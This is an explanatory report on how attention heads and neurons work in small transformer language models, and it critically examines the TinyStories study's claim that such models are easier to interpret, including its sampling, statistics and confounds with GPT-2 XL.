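# Attention heads and neurons in small language models: what they do, and whether small size makes them easier to interpret

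## Attention heads, neurons and what it means to interpret them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and it writes by repeatedly choosing one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each piece through a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier pieces, and neurons, which process the information at a single piece. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these parts compute and how they together produce the model's behaviour.

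Attention heads and neurons are hard to interpret in large models, which have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, many without any evident role. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained very small models on simple children's stories, saw heads and neurons with recognisable roles, and concluded that such models "appear to be substantially more interpretable than larger ones". Testing that claim requires knowing how heads and neurons work and deciding what "more interpretable" means.

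### One token through a transformer

Suppose a model receives the text "Lily found her" and must predict what follows. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the length *d* of a row is the model's width. The model looks up the row for "her" and adds a vector that marks the token's position in the text. The sum is the token's starting vector.

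Each block then adds two more vectors to it. The update, in the account by Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, is a plain sum:

h′ = h + a + f

Here h is the token's vector as it enters the block, a is the contribution of the attention heads, and f is the contribution of the feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Since blocks only ever add to it, a head in the first block can leave information there for a neuron in the fifth. (The formulas here omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

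Attention does all the mixing between tokens. For every token, a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. The query of the current token *i* and the key of token *j*, which is either *i* itself or an earlier token, give a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

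The number dₖ is the length of a key, and the sum runs over all tokens up to and including *i*. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ.

In an invented example, keys have length 4, and the query at "her" has dot products of 4 with the key of "Lily", 2 with that of "found" and 0 with that of "her" itself. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of what this head adds at "her" therefore comes from "Lily". Another learned matrix combines the outputs of all the heads in the block into the vector a.

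The residual vector contains information about both the word and its position, so attention weights can depend on either. In a local head, the weights depend mainly on the distance between tokens; for instance, the head may always give the previous token the most weight. In a semantic head, the weights depend mainly on which words are present.

The MLP works on each token separately. Its middle layer consists of neurons, usually four for each unit of width, and the activation of neuron *k* is

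nₖ = σ(rₖ · (h + a) + bₖ)

where rₖ is a learned vector, bₖ a learned constant, and σ a function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero. The activation is high when the residual vector points in roughly the direction of rₖ. Each neuron then adds its activation, times a second learned vector, to the residual stream; these additions, plus a constant, make up f. A full description of a neuron therefore has two halves: which tokens activate it, and what its output does to the computation that follows. A list of top-activating examples, the tokens on which a neuron's activation is highest, covers only the first half.

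After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at "her" into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns these scores into probabilities, perhaps high for "mom" and "ball" and close to zero for "the".

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that a person can recognise and that the model's activations encode. The token "dog" might have the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A network would be easiest to interpret if each neuron responded to exactly one feature, and researchers call such a neuron monosemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that fires in response to many different unrelated features. The features must be unrelated because a neuron that fires on "cat", "dog" and "duck" may just represent the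 single feature "animal".

In superposition, a whole layer or the residual stream represents more features than it has dimensions. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the network can do this by giving the features almost orthogonal directions. Because the directions overlap a little, each feature slightly interferes with reading the others. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, this works when few features are active on any one input and the network can tolerate some interference.

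Superposition is one cause of polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without it. A model with no more features than dimensions could still represent those features as directions that don't line up with individual neurons, and each neuron would then respond to several features. Superposition also doesn't make every neuron polysemantic. The small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to a single feature, in the same layer. Finding a few single-feature neurons in a model is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

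### Stories simple enough for a small model

When Eldan and Li began, models with about 125 million parameters (learned numbers) could rarely produce more than a few words of consistent English. They suspected that the training data was part of the problem, because a model trained on web text has to learn facts from every field along with grammar. They wondered whether a small model could write well if its training text covered much less.

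They collected about 1,500 basic words that a child of three or four would know. For each story, they drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random and asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, to write a short tale in very simple language using all three. One prompt asked for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient". Many prompts also required a feature such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. These random requirements were meant to make the stories more varied, because the models repeated themselves heavily without them. They only partly worked. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories.

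Eldan and Li trained models of many shapes on this text, had each model complete about 50 story openings ten times each, and asked GPT-4 to grade the completions out of ten. They scored instruction-following using a variant of the dataset that places instructions before each story.

| Width | Layers | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.34 |
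| 128 | 8 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 6.87 |
| 128 | 12 | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.94 |
| 768 | 1 | 7.35 | 7.25 | 5.81 |
| 768 | 2 | 8.01 | 8.42 | 7.97 |
| 768 | 8 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 8.36 |

GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters and was trained on web pages, scored 6.43 for grammar and 6.04 for consistency on the same test. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 improved consistency most. Adding depth improved instruction-following most. A single layer of width 768 followed instructions worse than twelve layers of width 128, although its block has about three times as many parameters as all twelve. In the completions, the one-layer model got some common facts right but failed every prompt that required it to keep track of names and objects, while the model of width 64 failed every factual prompt but kept track several times. Eldan and Li inferred that width matters more for knowledge and depth more for context.

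These scores are out of date, because they come from a 2023 grader and newer models of the same size write better. Finke and colleagues trained models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters on a more varied set of stories and found that they outscored TinyStories-33M, one of Eldan and Li's models. Much of the gain came from a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens fitted to the stories.

The simplicity of children's language does not appear to explain why the recipe works. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) rebuilt the dataset with an openly available model, then used the same template to make a second version with vocabulary from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and college-educated readers as its audience. The first version scored at about a second-grade level on a standard readability formula, and the second scored between ninth and tenth grade. Small models learned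 both versions. A 33-million-parameter model trained on the adult stories continued them about as coherently as Llama-3.1-70B, which is about two thousand times larger. Coherence also emerged earlier in training than it did with the children's stories.

Repetition in the training data predicted how close a model came to matching that data's coherence. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found far fewer distinct short token sequences in the synthetic stories than in ordinary web text. Models trained on the stories were nearly as coherent as their training data, while models trained on web text fell well short of theirs, even where that text was no harder to read than the adult stories. Coherence also dropped on prompts from outside the training domain.

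A TinyStories model is smaller than GPT-2, but it was also trained only on narrow, repetitive text. If its neurons turn out to be easier to interpret, either difference could be the reason, so comparing the two models cannot show that small size is the cause.

### What counts as small

In this report, a small model has roughly 1 million to 100 million parameters. The largest model Eldan and Li trained on their stories had about 80 million. GPT-2 XL, which they usually use for comparison, has 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

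Published sizes for small models are not always comparable, because some papers count the embeddings and others don't. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the usual formulas. The embeddings have (vocabulary + context length) × *d* parameters, counting context length only if the model learns its position vectors. The blocks have about 12 × layers × *d*² parameters, because each block has four *d*-by-*d* matrices in attention and two matrices of size *d* by 4*d* in the MLP.

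Finke and colleagues list TinyStories-33M at 68 million parameters. Its four layers, with a width of 768, hold 28 million, the embeddings for its 50,257-token vocabulary hold nearly 39 million, and position vectors and minor items make up the rest. Finke and colleagues say the figure in the name is lower because TinyStories names leave out the embeddings. In *Actual number of parameters?*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, keenanpepper offers another explanation, based on Eldan and Li's statement that they kept only the 10,000 most common tokens. With that vocabulary, TinyStories-1M would have 1.17 million parameters, close to its name, while the released file has 3.75 million. Neither explanation gives 33 million for TinyStories-33M, since leaving out the embeddings gives 28 million and using a 10,000-token vocabulary gives about 36 million.

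Whether a parameter count includes embeddings can affect a study's conclusions. Two well-known studies disagreed about how model size should grow with computing power, and Pearce and Song traced much of the disagreement to one team leaving out embeddings while working with small models. They recommend reporting total parameters, as do Finke and colleagues. Judging how much there is to interpret also requires looking at the blocks, because the embeddings contain no heads or neurons. In the released TinyStories-1M, token embeddings make up 86% of the parameters, and the eight blocks contain 2,048 neurons, compared with 307,200 in GPT-2 XL.

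### Three meanings of "easier to interpret"

As that last comparison shows, a small model is easier to interpret in one sense, because it has fewer parts to describe. A team could read through 2,048 neurons by hand in a few weeks, but nobody would try that with 307,200. We can't judge from these counts, however, whether the descriptions would be any good.

A stronger claim is that each part of a small model is easier to describe. A neuron picked at random would be more likely to be monosemantic, or a head more likely to follow a rule that one can state in a sentence. Eldan and Li offered observations relevant to this claim, such as a neuron that fired on the subjects of sentences, as "preliminary evidence". But having fewer neurons can also make each one harder to describe. If a narrower model has to fit nearly as many features into fewer dimensions, it may need more superposition.

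The most demanding sense is coverage, meaning that the descriptions together account for more of what the model does. To show this, one has to put a description in place of the part and check that the model still behaves as before, or show that a circuit, a subset of the parts and their connections, carries out some behaviour without the rest. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies the first test to attention heads by replacing them with short programs and measuring the effect on the model's performance. It also notes that the usual written descriptions of neurons do not allow such a test, because an English sentence cannot replace a neuron in the model's computation.

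Clear descriptions of some neurons may leave out much of what a network does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes an attempt to make networks easier to interpret by changing the function σ inside the MLP. More neurons became monosemantic, but the rest became harder to interpret. Counting monosemantic neurons would make this look like progress even if the important computation had moved into the other neurons.

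Coverage also depends on how much a model can do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes models of five layers and width 256, trained on TinyStories, whose neurons specialise in surface syntax, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions. Models of that size cannot represent features for abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies. A complete account of such a model would therefore explain only how it handles simple stories. Finding out whether the same methods would work on a more capable model requires comparisons across sizes.

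## The 2023 TinyStories study: what its authors saw in heads and neurons

Eldan and Li looked for recognisable roles among the attention heads of a model with one wide layer and the neurons of a model with eight very narrow layers. For comparison, they looked at two neurons in GPT-2 XL. They judged all of these heads and neurons by eye.

### Sixteen heads and a story about a banana

Eldan and Li studied attention heads in a model with one block, a width of 1,024 and 16 heads. They chose it because no later block transforms the heads' output, so they expected the heads to have clearer functions than those of a deeper model. The heads still don't determine the final prediction alone, because their output also passes through the block's 4,096 neurons. The model is small only in depth, and is wider than GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768. GPT-4 graded its stories at 7.77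 for grammar and 7.47 for consistency, but only 6.09 for following instructions.

Eldan and Li gave this model the start of a story and let it write the rest. In the full paragraph, Lucy can't find a banana, Tom offers to help, they go to the park and find one, and Lucy thanks him. For each head, Eldan and Li then plotted how much weight each token gave to the tokens before it. One token "attends to" another when this weight is large.

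Several heads were local, meaning that each token attended to whatever was a certain distance before it. The distance differed from head to head. Eldan and Li show seven attention maps of this kind. Some layers in GPT-Neo, the architecture they used, can attend only to the last 256 tokens, but this limit did not force the pattern, because the input paragraph is much shorter than that.

Three other heads were semantic:

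- In one, "the" and "a" attended to "banana".
- In another, "the" and "a" attended to "park".
- In a third, most words attended to "Tom" and "Lucy".

Eldan and Li thought it made sense for a model to need both kinds of head. Commas and words such as "the", "a" and "and" depend mostly on the few words just before them, so local heads should be enough to predict them. Nearby words don't usually reveal which character or object comes next, so the model has to look further back in the story. An article such as "the" is a sensible place to do this, because the next word is often a noun and a head that attends to "banana" supplies a good candidate.

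The paragraph only partly supports this account. Of its seven articles, the first comes before any "banana", so only the other six can attend to one. "Banana" follows three of those six. The other three are followed by "park", "while" and "good", so if the head promotes "banana" there too, the rest of the model must override it. Eldan and Li noticed one of these cases, in which the "the" in "the park" attends to "banana" but the model still correctly writes "park".

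The "park" head fits their account less well. The word "park" occurs only once in the paragraph, so no head could have fetched it from earlier in the story. The model more likely predicted it from the preceding words, "go to the", which is the kind of prediction Eldan and Li assign to local heads. Later articles attend to "park", but it is never the next word again. The head may still do something useful, such as keeping track of the setting, but an attention map shows only where a head collects information, not what it passes on or how the model uses it.

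Seven of the layer's 16 heads are local and three are semantic, but Eldan and Li don't assign the other six to either group. They mention heads that attend to the subject or the end of a sentence, and heads that specialise in generating nouns, verbs or punctuation, but they show no maps for these. They take their methods for classifying and plotting heads from two 2019 studies, one by Elena Voita and colleagues and one by Kevin Clark and colleagues, but don't count the heads in each class.

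### How clean was the split?

Eldan and Li discussed the division soon after publication on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The Tiny Model Revolution with Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li*. Eldan called it a dichotomy, with "hardly a mix between the two", and said he had expected every head to attend to a little of everything. Li added that they had seen this only in a model with one attention block and had not really checked deeper ones.

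The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, compared the local heads to ALiBi, a technique for helping models handle long texts. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to distance:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ − m(i − j)

The designer sets a different rate m for each head, so some heads favour close tokens much more strongly than others. Li thought the TinyStories model had learned something similar during training. Its only information about position comes from a vector added to each token, so it had to learn which distances are useful. In his view, short-range heads handle grammar, and longer-range heads connect repeated mentions of a character or keep the content consistent.

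Eldan pointed out that in ALiBi, the query and key still contribute to every score, so each head mixes content with distance. In the TinyStories model, by contrast, he saw some heads that depended on distance alone and others that depended on meaning alone. Testing this would require measuring, across many texts, how much of each head's attention can be explained by distance. From a single paragraph, it is hard even to tell what a semantic head responds to. The "banana" head could be responding to objects, food, the last noun in the opening sentence, or the thing the characters want.

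Eldan and Li ran one experiment on the number of heads, to study performance. In one-layer models of width 768, going from two heads to eight reduced the error in predicting the next token (the evaluation loss) from 1.58 to 1.54 and raised the consistency score from 6.38 to 7.02. This would make sense if different heads do different jobs, since two heads can apply only two attention patterns at once. But extra heads could also help without any of them having a role a person could name.

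Eldan and Li did not examine heads in any larger model, so their observations cannot show that heads in small models are clearer. Other researchers have found heads with recognisable roles in GPT-2. According to *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), many GPT-2 heads specialise in particular parts of speech, and others link an acronym to the phrase it stands for or match paired punctuation. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) covers GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer model trained on web pages, and lists a head that attends to the previous token, one that copies prepositions and one that handles constructions such as "either A or B". Heads may be less clean in GPT-2 than in the one-layer model, because the 2019 study found that most heads captured several types of pattern. But nobody has shown that the one-layer model's heads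 would look any cleaner if someone studied them across as many texts.

### Four neurons in a one-million-parameter model

To study neurons, Eldan and Li switched to a model with eight layers, a width of 64 and about a million parameters. Its stories were among the weakest in the study. They ran 20 stories from their dataset through it, about 8,000 tokens, and recorded each neuron's activation at each token. For a given neuron, they printed the sentences containing the tokens that activated it most and looked for something those tokens shared.

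Eldan and Li began with the first two neurons in layer 7, the second-to-last layer. They reasoned that most of the model's layers have already processed each token by that point, whereas the last layer may discard information that doesn't help predict the next token. Taking the first two neurons is a fair way to sample because the order of neurons is arbitrary, and swapping two of them, together with their input and output weights, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. They then added the first neuron of layer 6 and the neuron with the highest single activation anywhere in the model.

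| Neuron | Basis of selection | Role assigned | What the printed sentences share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, no. 1 | First in its layer | Pronouns that are the subject | All six contain speech that opens with "I" or "We" |
| Layer 7, no. 2 | Second in its layer | The action in the sentence | Four of six contain "push" or "pushed" |
| Layer 6, no. 1 | First in its layer | Adjectives | All six have an adjective directly before a noun |
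| Layer 7, no. 54 | Highest activation in the model | First appearance of the protagonist | All five contain "named" followed by a name |

These patterns are striking for such a small model and unlikely to be accidents, since ordinary stories contain, for instance, plenty of sentences without an adjective before a noun. But the right description of each pattern is uncertain, because the examples fit narrower rules as well as the ones Eldan and Li proposed.

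If the pronoun neuron responds to subject pronouns in general, it should also fire on "she" in "She ran home". But the printed sentences would look the same if it fired only on "I" and "we" at the start of a quotation. In that case it would detect a particular position in dialogue, and "subject" would be the wrong word. The action neuron has a broader set of examples, including "flew", "kicked", "saw" and "found". Those are all past-tense verbs, so the neuron could be responding to tense as much as to action.

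The adjective neuron supports a weaker claim than the other two. A model can often identify a word's part of speech, such as adjective, from the word alone, but it needs the rest of the sentence to identify a grammatical role. A noun follows the adjective in every example, so the neuron may also help the model predict nouns. Checking this would require examining the neuron's output, and Eldan and Li looked only at what activates it.

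The protagonist neuron could also be described as firing on any name after "named". In these stories, the two descriptions usually apply to the same names, because so many of the stories open with a formula such as "there was a little girl named". Testing the neuron on other sentences would help distinguish them. Examples include "One day, Sue found a box", which can introduce a protagonist without "named", and "Sue had a dog named Rex", which uses the word for a minor character.

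In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Eldan said he found the protagonist neuron plausible because a programmer writing code to complete stories would probably include a function to locate the main character, whose name comes up repeatedly. He suspected that an attention head then reads the neuron's output and copies the name to later places in the story, but said the researchers hadn't checked this enough to be sure.

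Within each block, attention comes before the neurons, so only a head in layer 8 could read the output of a neuron in layer 7. In the one-layer model, no head can read a neuron's output, because attention runs first. The head that attends to "Tom" and "Lucy" is in that one-layer model and the neuron that fires on new names is in a different model, so they are not parts of one mechanism.

### The comparison with GPT-2 XL

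Eldan and Li repeated the procedure on two neurons in GPT-2 XL and found no apparent role for either. Both are from layer 12 according to the text, but the figure labels one as layer 13. The sentences for one neuron include "It's not safe to play in the fog" and "Lucy was very upset". Those for the other involve a navy, a spot in the sea and friendly dinosaurs. Eldan said in the interview that the same neuron fired sometimes on nouns and sometimes on verbs.

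The two models differ in much more than size:

| | TinyStories model | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 1 million | 1.5 billion |
| Training text | Synthetic children's stories | 8 million web pages |
| Layers | 8 | 48 |
| Width | 64 | 1,600 |
| Neurons | 2,048 | 307,200 |
| Layers examined | 6 and 7 | 12 and 13 |
| Text used in the test | Stories like its training data | Stories unlike most of its training data |

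The choice of test text may matter most. OpenAI's *Better language models* describes GPT-2's training data as 40 gigabytes of internet text. A neuron in GPT-2 XL could respond to one clear feature, such as web addresses or sports results, that never appears in 20 children's stories. The procedure would still return the neuron's highest activations in those stories, but these might all be very low, on tokens with nothing in common. The neuron would then wrongly appear to have no role. The TinyStories model avoided this problem because it was tested on the kind of text it was trained on.

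Training data also seems to affect how easy neurons are to interpret. Finke and colleagues found that models trained on their more varied stories were more interpretable than models trained on TinyStories. Switching from stories to web pages could make a larger difference than switching between two sets of simple stories.

The difference in layers is harder to judge. Eldan and Li chose the small model's second-to-last layer, layer 7, because most of the processing has happened by then, but layer 12 is only a quarter of the way through GPT-2 XL. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a method that summarises neurons as graphs of token sequences worked well in the early layers of another type of transformer and gradually less well in later ones. If GPT-2 XL follows the same trend, its neurons should have been easier to interpret because they came from an early layer, which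 would strengthen Eldan and Li's conclusion. But layer 12 also comes after more processing steps than layer 7, and the evidence doesn't show whether the number of steps or the relative position matters more.

Eldan and Li could have isolated the effect of size much better by comparing neurons at the same relative depth in their smallest and largest TinyStories models. That comparison would have kept the training data and the test text the same, though it could not have shown what happens at 1.5 billion parameters.

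### What five neurons can show

Even if none of these differences mattered and Eldan and Li judged each neuron correctly, the sample would still be very small. The protagonist neuron has to be left out because they picked it for its unusually high activation, so it may not be typical. That leaves three neurons in the small model, all clear, and two in GPT-2 XL, both unclear.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split if clear neurons were equally common in both models. Three of the five neurons are clear. The number of ways to choose which three is

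5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

and all ten are equally likely if the model makes no difference. Only one of them puts all three clear neurons in the small model, so the probability is 1/10.

A comparison of three neurons with two could not have given a stronger result. A third unclear neuron from GPT-2 XL would have lowered the probability to 1/20, and ten neurons from each model, split just as perfectly, would have lowered it to 1 in 184,756. The calculation also assumes that Eldan and Li chose layer 6 before seeing what its first neuron did, but they give no reason for the choice. Without the layer 6 neuron, the comparison is two against two, and the probability rises to 1/6.

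With so few neurons sampled, the share of clear neurons in each model is very uncertain. If only 37% of the small model's neurons were clear, three picked arbitrarily would still all be clear about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If 78% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were clear, two picked arbitrarily would both be unclear about as often (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The data therefore do not rule out that clear neurons are more common in the larger model.

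Other evidence makes that unlikely. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL and measured how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, the predictions closely matched the activations, with a correlation of at least 0.8, for just over 1,000 neurons, or about a third of one per cent. Two neurons picked at random would therefore both fall outside this group more than 99% of the time. Even that count may be too high, because *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates among the most confident descriptions.

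Eldan and Li were therefore probably right that a typical GPT-2 XL neuron has no simple description. But most of the small model's neurons might fail the same test, which requires a correlation of 0.8 over all of a neuron's activations. The three clear neurons have only met a much easier standard, a common theme in six sentences.

Eldan and Li also knew which model each neuron came from when they judged it, and they were the ones proposing that small models are clearer. "At least the two of us could not find any common meaning", Eldan said of the GPT-2 XL neurons in The Cognitive Revolution interview. A safer procedure would mix sentences from both models and give them to people who don't know the source. Eldan and Li had no grammatical labels, so they couldn't count how often the pronoun neuron fired on other words or failed to fire at a subject. They also didn't use ablation, which would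 have meant switching off the pronoun neuron to see whether the model became worse at anything in particular.

Eldan and Li vary in how strongly they state their findings on interpretability, and their observations support only the most cautious version. In the section on interpretability, they warn that their "preliminary evidence" is "by no means exhaustive" and attribute clear roles only to "some neurons". They go further in the introduction, where they call the models "substantially more interpretable" and say that neurons typically respond to tokens with a clear common role. In the conclusion, they write that they "have shown" that these models have "much higher interpretability than larger ones".

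### Why a small model might have clearer parts

In the interview, Eldan gave a reason to expect the pattern even without a larger sample. Many settings of a network's weights solve the same problem equally well. In most of them, every neuron does a little of everything, and nothing in training discourages this. But neurons are also where the network applies its nonlinear function, and a small network has few of them. Eldan thought the messy solutions need more neurons than a small network has, so it has "no choice" but to give each neuron a meaningful task. Li made a similar argument about heads, saying that a large model has enough of them to use five for what one could do.

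This argument conflicts with the concern that a narrow model may need more superposition. Eldan expected that having few neurons would push a model to align features with single neurons, but according to the superposition argument, it would make features share neurons.

Labenz suggested another possibility, that large models have just as many clear neurons as small ones, scattered among a vast number of others. Li agreed that this could be right, and said that GPT-4 might well contain neurons that keep the main character consistent, but nobody would know where to look. Li also thought that small models learn only basic skills, which are easier to understand. If so, their neurons would be clearer because the models do less, and a small model that could do more would lose this advantage.

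If Labenz is right, a thorough search of a large model should turn up neurons as clear as those in the small one, but the search should mostly fail if Eldan is right that the large model spreads the same feature over many neurons.

*How polysemantic can one neuron be?* (Anders, 2024) studied how features correspond to neurons in one of the larger models that Eldan and Li released, which has two layers and 33 million parameters. Anders used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. This one had 32,768 features and used about 30 of them per token. It captured much, but not all, of what the neurons do. Replacing the real activations with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by about 25%, compared with 115% for switching the neurons off.

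For each feature, Anders then found the neuron that contributed most to its direction. Many neurons came first for only a handful of features, but neuron 703 came first for 475. A neuron can come first while making up only a small part of a direction, so this doesn't show that neuron 703 had 475 separate roles. Anders labelled about 150 of these features by hand. Those with the strongest activations were fairly easy to label, and included story openings and verbs ending in "-ing", but neuron 703 made up little of their directions. The features that pointed most strongly along neuron 703 were harder to interpret.

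Most of the features Anders examined were spread over more than ten neurons. If Eldan's argument is right, features in a small enough model should align with neurons instead. The argument could still hold for the 1-million-parameter model, but the alignment would then have to break down by 33 million parameters, which is well within the range of small models.

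## What the mathematics predicts about heads and neurons in a small model

The formula for attention allows a head to be local, semantic or anything in between. In the first block of a model like those of Eldan and Li, the vector at token *i* is the sum of a word vector eᵢ and a position vector pᵢ. The attention score is therefore

sᵢⱼ = (eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (eⱼ + pⱼ)

where W_QK is a single matrix that combines the head's query matrix, its key matrix and the division by √dₖ. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, which Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, wrote out and examined one by one.

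| Term | What it depends on | Example of what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| eᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ | Both words | "The" attends to "banana", wherever it stands |
| pᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ | Both positions | Every token attends to the one before it |
| eᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ | Current word, other token's position | "The" attends to the first token of the text |
| pᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ | Current position, other word | The tenth token attends to "banana" |

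A head is semantic if the word-word term dominates and local if the position-position term does. It is mixed if both terms are large, or if either of the two cross terms is large.

The position-position term makes a head local only if it depends on the distance between the two tokens rather than on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can happen. Suppose two coordinates of the position vector move around a circle, so that pᵢ = (cos ωi, sin ωi), and W_QK rotates the second token's pair by an angle ωr. The term then equals cos(ω(i − j − r)), which is largest when the other token is exactly *r* places back. Heads with different rotations attend most strongly to different distances, as Eldan and Li's local heads did. With a single circle, the term repeats as the distance grows, so a head needs several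 circles with different speeds to single out one distance. Some designers build these circles into their models. Eldan and Li's models learn their position vectors, so training would have to produce something similar.

The cross terms are probably small in most heads. A word can appear almost anywhere in a text, so linking words to absolute positions gains little. Ke and colleagues plotted all four terms for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and found that the cross terms looked nearly uniform. *DeBERTa* (2020) argues that such terms matter in models that encode relative positions, where linking a word to a relative position such as "two places back" can be useful. TinyStories may also be a partial exception. Many of its stories open with "once upon a time", so some words tend to appear at particular positions, as long as the training sequences start at the beginning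 of stories.

The expansion is exact only in the first block, because later blocks receive vectors that already contain the output of earlier heads and neurons. In Eldan and Li's one-layer model, it is exact for all 16 heads.

### What happens when "banana" moves

If a head's score at "the" in the four tokens "put banana near the" is 3 for "banana" and 0 for the other three tokens, "banana" receives e³ / (e³ + 3e⁰) = 20.09 / 23.09, or 87% of the attention, and the others get about 4% each. Three different heads could produce this result, and moving "banana" to the front would distinguish them.

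| Head | Scores at "the" | Attention to "banana" in "put banana near the" | In "banana put near the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3 for the token two places back | 87% | 4% |
| Semantic | 3 for the word "banana" | 87% | 87% |
| Mixed | 1.5 for each | 87% | 41% |

In the second text, 87% of the local head's attention goes to "put". The mixed head splits most of its attention equally between "put" and "banana".

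In Eldan and Li's paragraph, the articles that attend to "banana" are at various distances from it, which is evidence against a purely local head. A mostly semantic head with some preference for nearby words could still produce much the same attention pattern.

Nothing in the expansion pushes heads towards the extremes, so it doesn't explain why Eldan saw "hardly a mix". A possible reason is that a mixed task can produce a head of one kind. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, using a single head simple enough to analyse exactly, trained on random vectors in place of words. The head had to imitate a target whose attention was partly positional and partly semantic, with a positional share of 30% in the main example. With little data, the best-fitting weights lined up with the position vectors and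 had no overlap with the semantic part of the target. Past a threshold amount of data, the best solution switched abruptly to following the semantic part and ignoring the position vectors.

This may not carry over to TinyStories. The head that Cui and colleagues analysed compares tokens along a single direction, so using it more for position leaves less of it for meaning. Each head in Eldan and Li's model has keys of length 64 and can use up to 64 directions, enough for both. The analysis also determines only which solution is best. When Cui and colleagues trained the head from random starting weights, it could reach either solution or get stuck in a different one.

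### Rotary encoding and the 256-token window

Many newer models have no position vectors. They use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write the score as

sᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀ Rʲ⁻ⁱ kⱼ

where R rotates the coordinates in pairs, each pair at its own speed. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. The four separate terms are gone, because position now acts directly on the query and key.

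Local and semantic heads are still possible. If a head's queries and keys are almost the same for every word, only the rotation distinguishes one token from another, and the fast pairs make the score drop sharply away from the distance where it peaks. A semantic head can rely on the slow pairs, because the slowest turns by only 0.01 radians over 100 tokens, which barely changes the score.

Barbero and colleagues proved that a rotary head can put nearly all its attention on the previous token. They also proved that a head with no position information cannot, because in a text that repeats one word, it gives every copy the same score. Clean local heads don't require a small model, since the team also found them in Gemma 7B, a Google model roughly a hundred times the size of the largest TinyStories model. One head in Gemma's first layer attends to the current token and another to the previous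 one, apparently regardless of the words.

Gemma 7B also has a mixed head, which attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to a marker at the start of the text. Adding scores is enough to produce this behaviour. An apostrophe in the previous position gets one score for its identity and another for its position. The start marker's score must be higher than either of these alone but lower than their sum.

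The 256-token limit on some of Eldan and Li's layers would not produce local heads, even in a longer text. The limit sets the attention weights of all tokens outside the window to zero and leaves the scores inside it unchanged. If those scores were equal, each of the 256 tokens would get 0.4% of the attention, so the head would not focus on one distance.

The window could have had more influence during training. The 20 stories that Eldan and Li used to study neurons average about 400 tokens, so a head in a windowed layer could not attend to the opening sentence from the end of a typical story. The window limits how far back a semantic head can attend to a name, but it does not make any head favor one distance over another within that limit.

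### One layer of attention as a table of word patterns

To find out what a head does with the information it collects, Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers that have attention heads but no neurons. With one layer, the scores for the next token after token *i* are

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ wʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

Here tⱼ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at token *j*'s vocabulary entry, W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. W_OVʰ is the product of head *h*'s value and output matrices. The first part of the formula predicts the next token from the current one alone, which helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". The second part adds up the heads' contributions.

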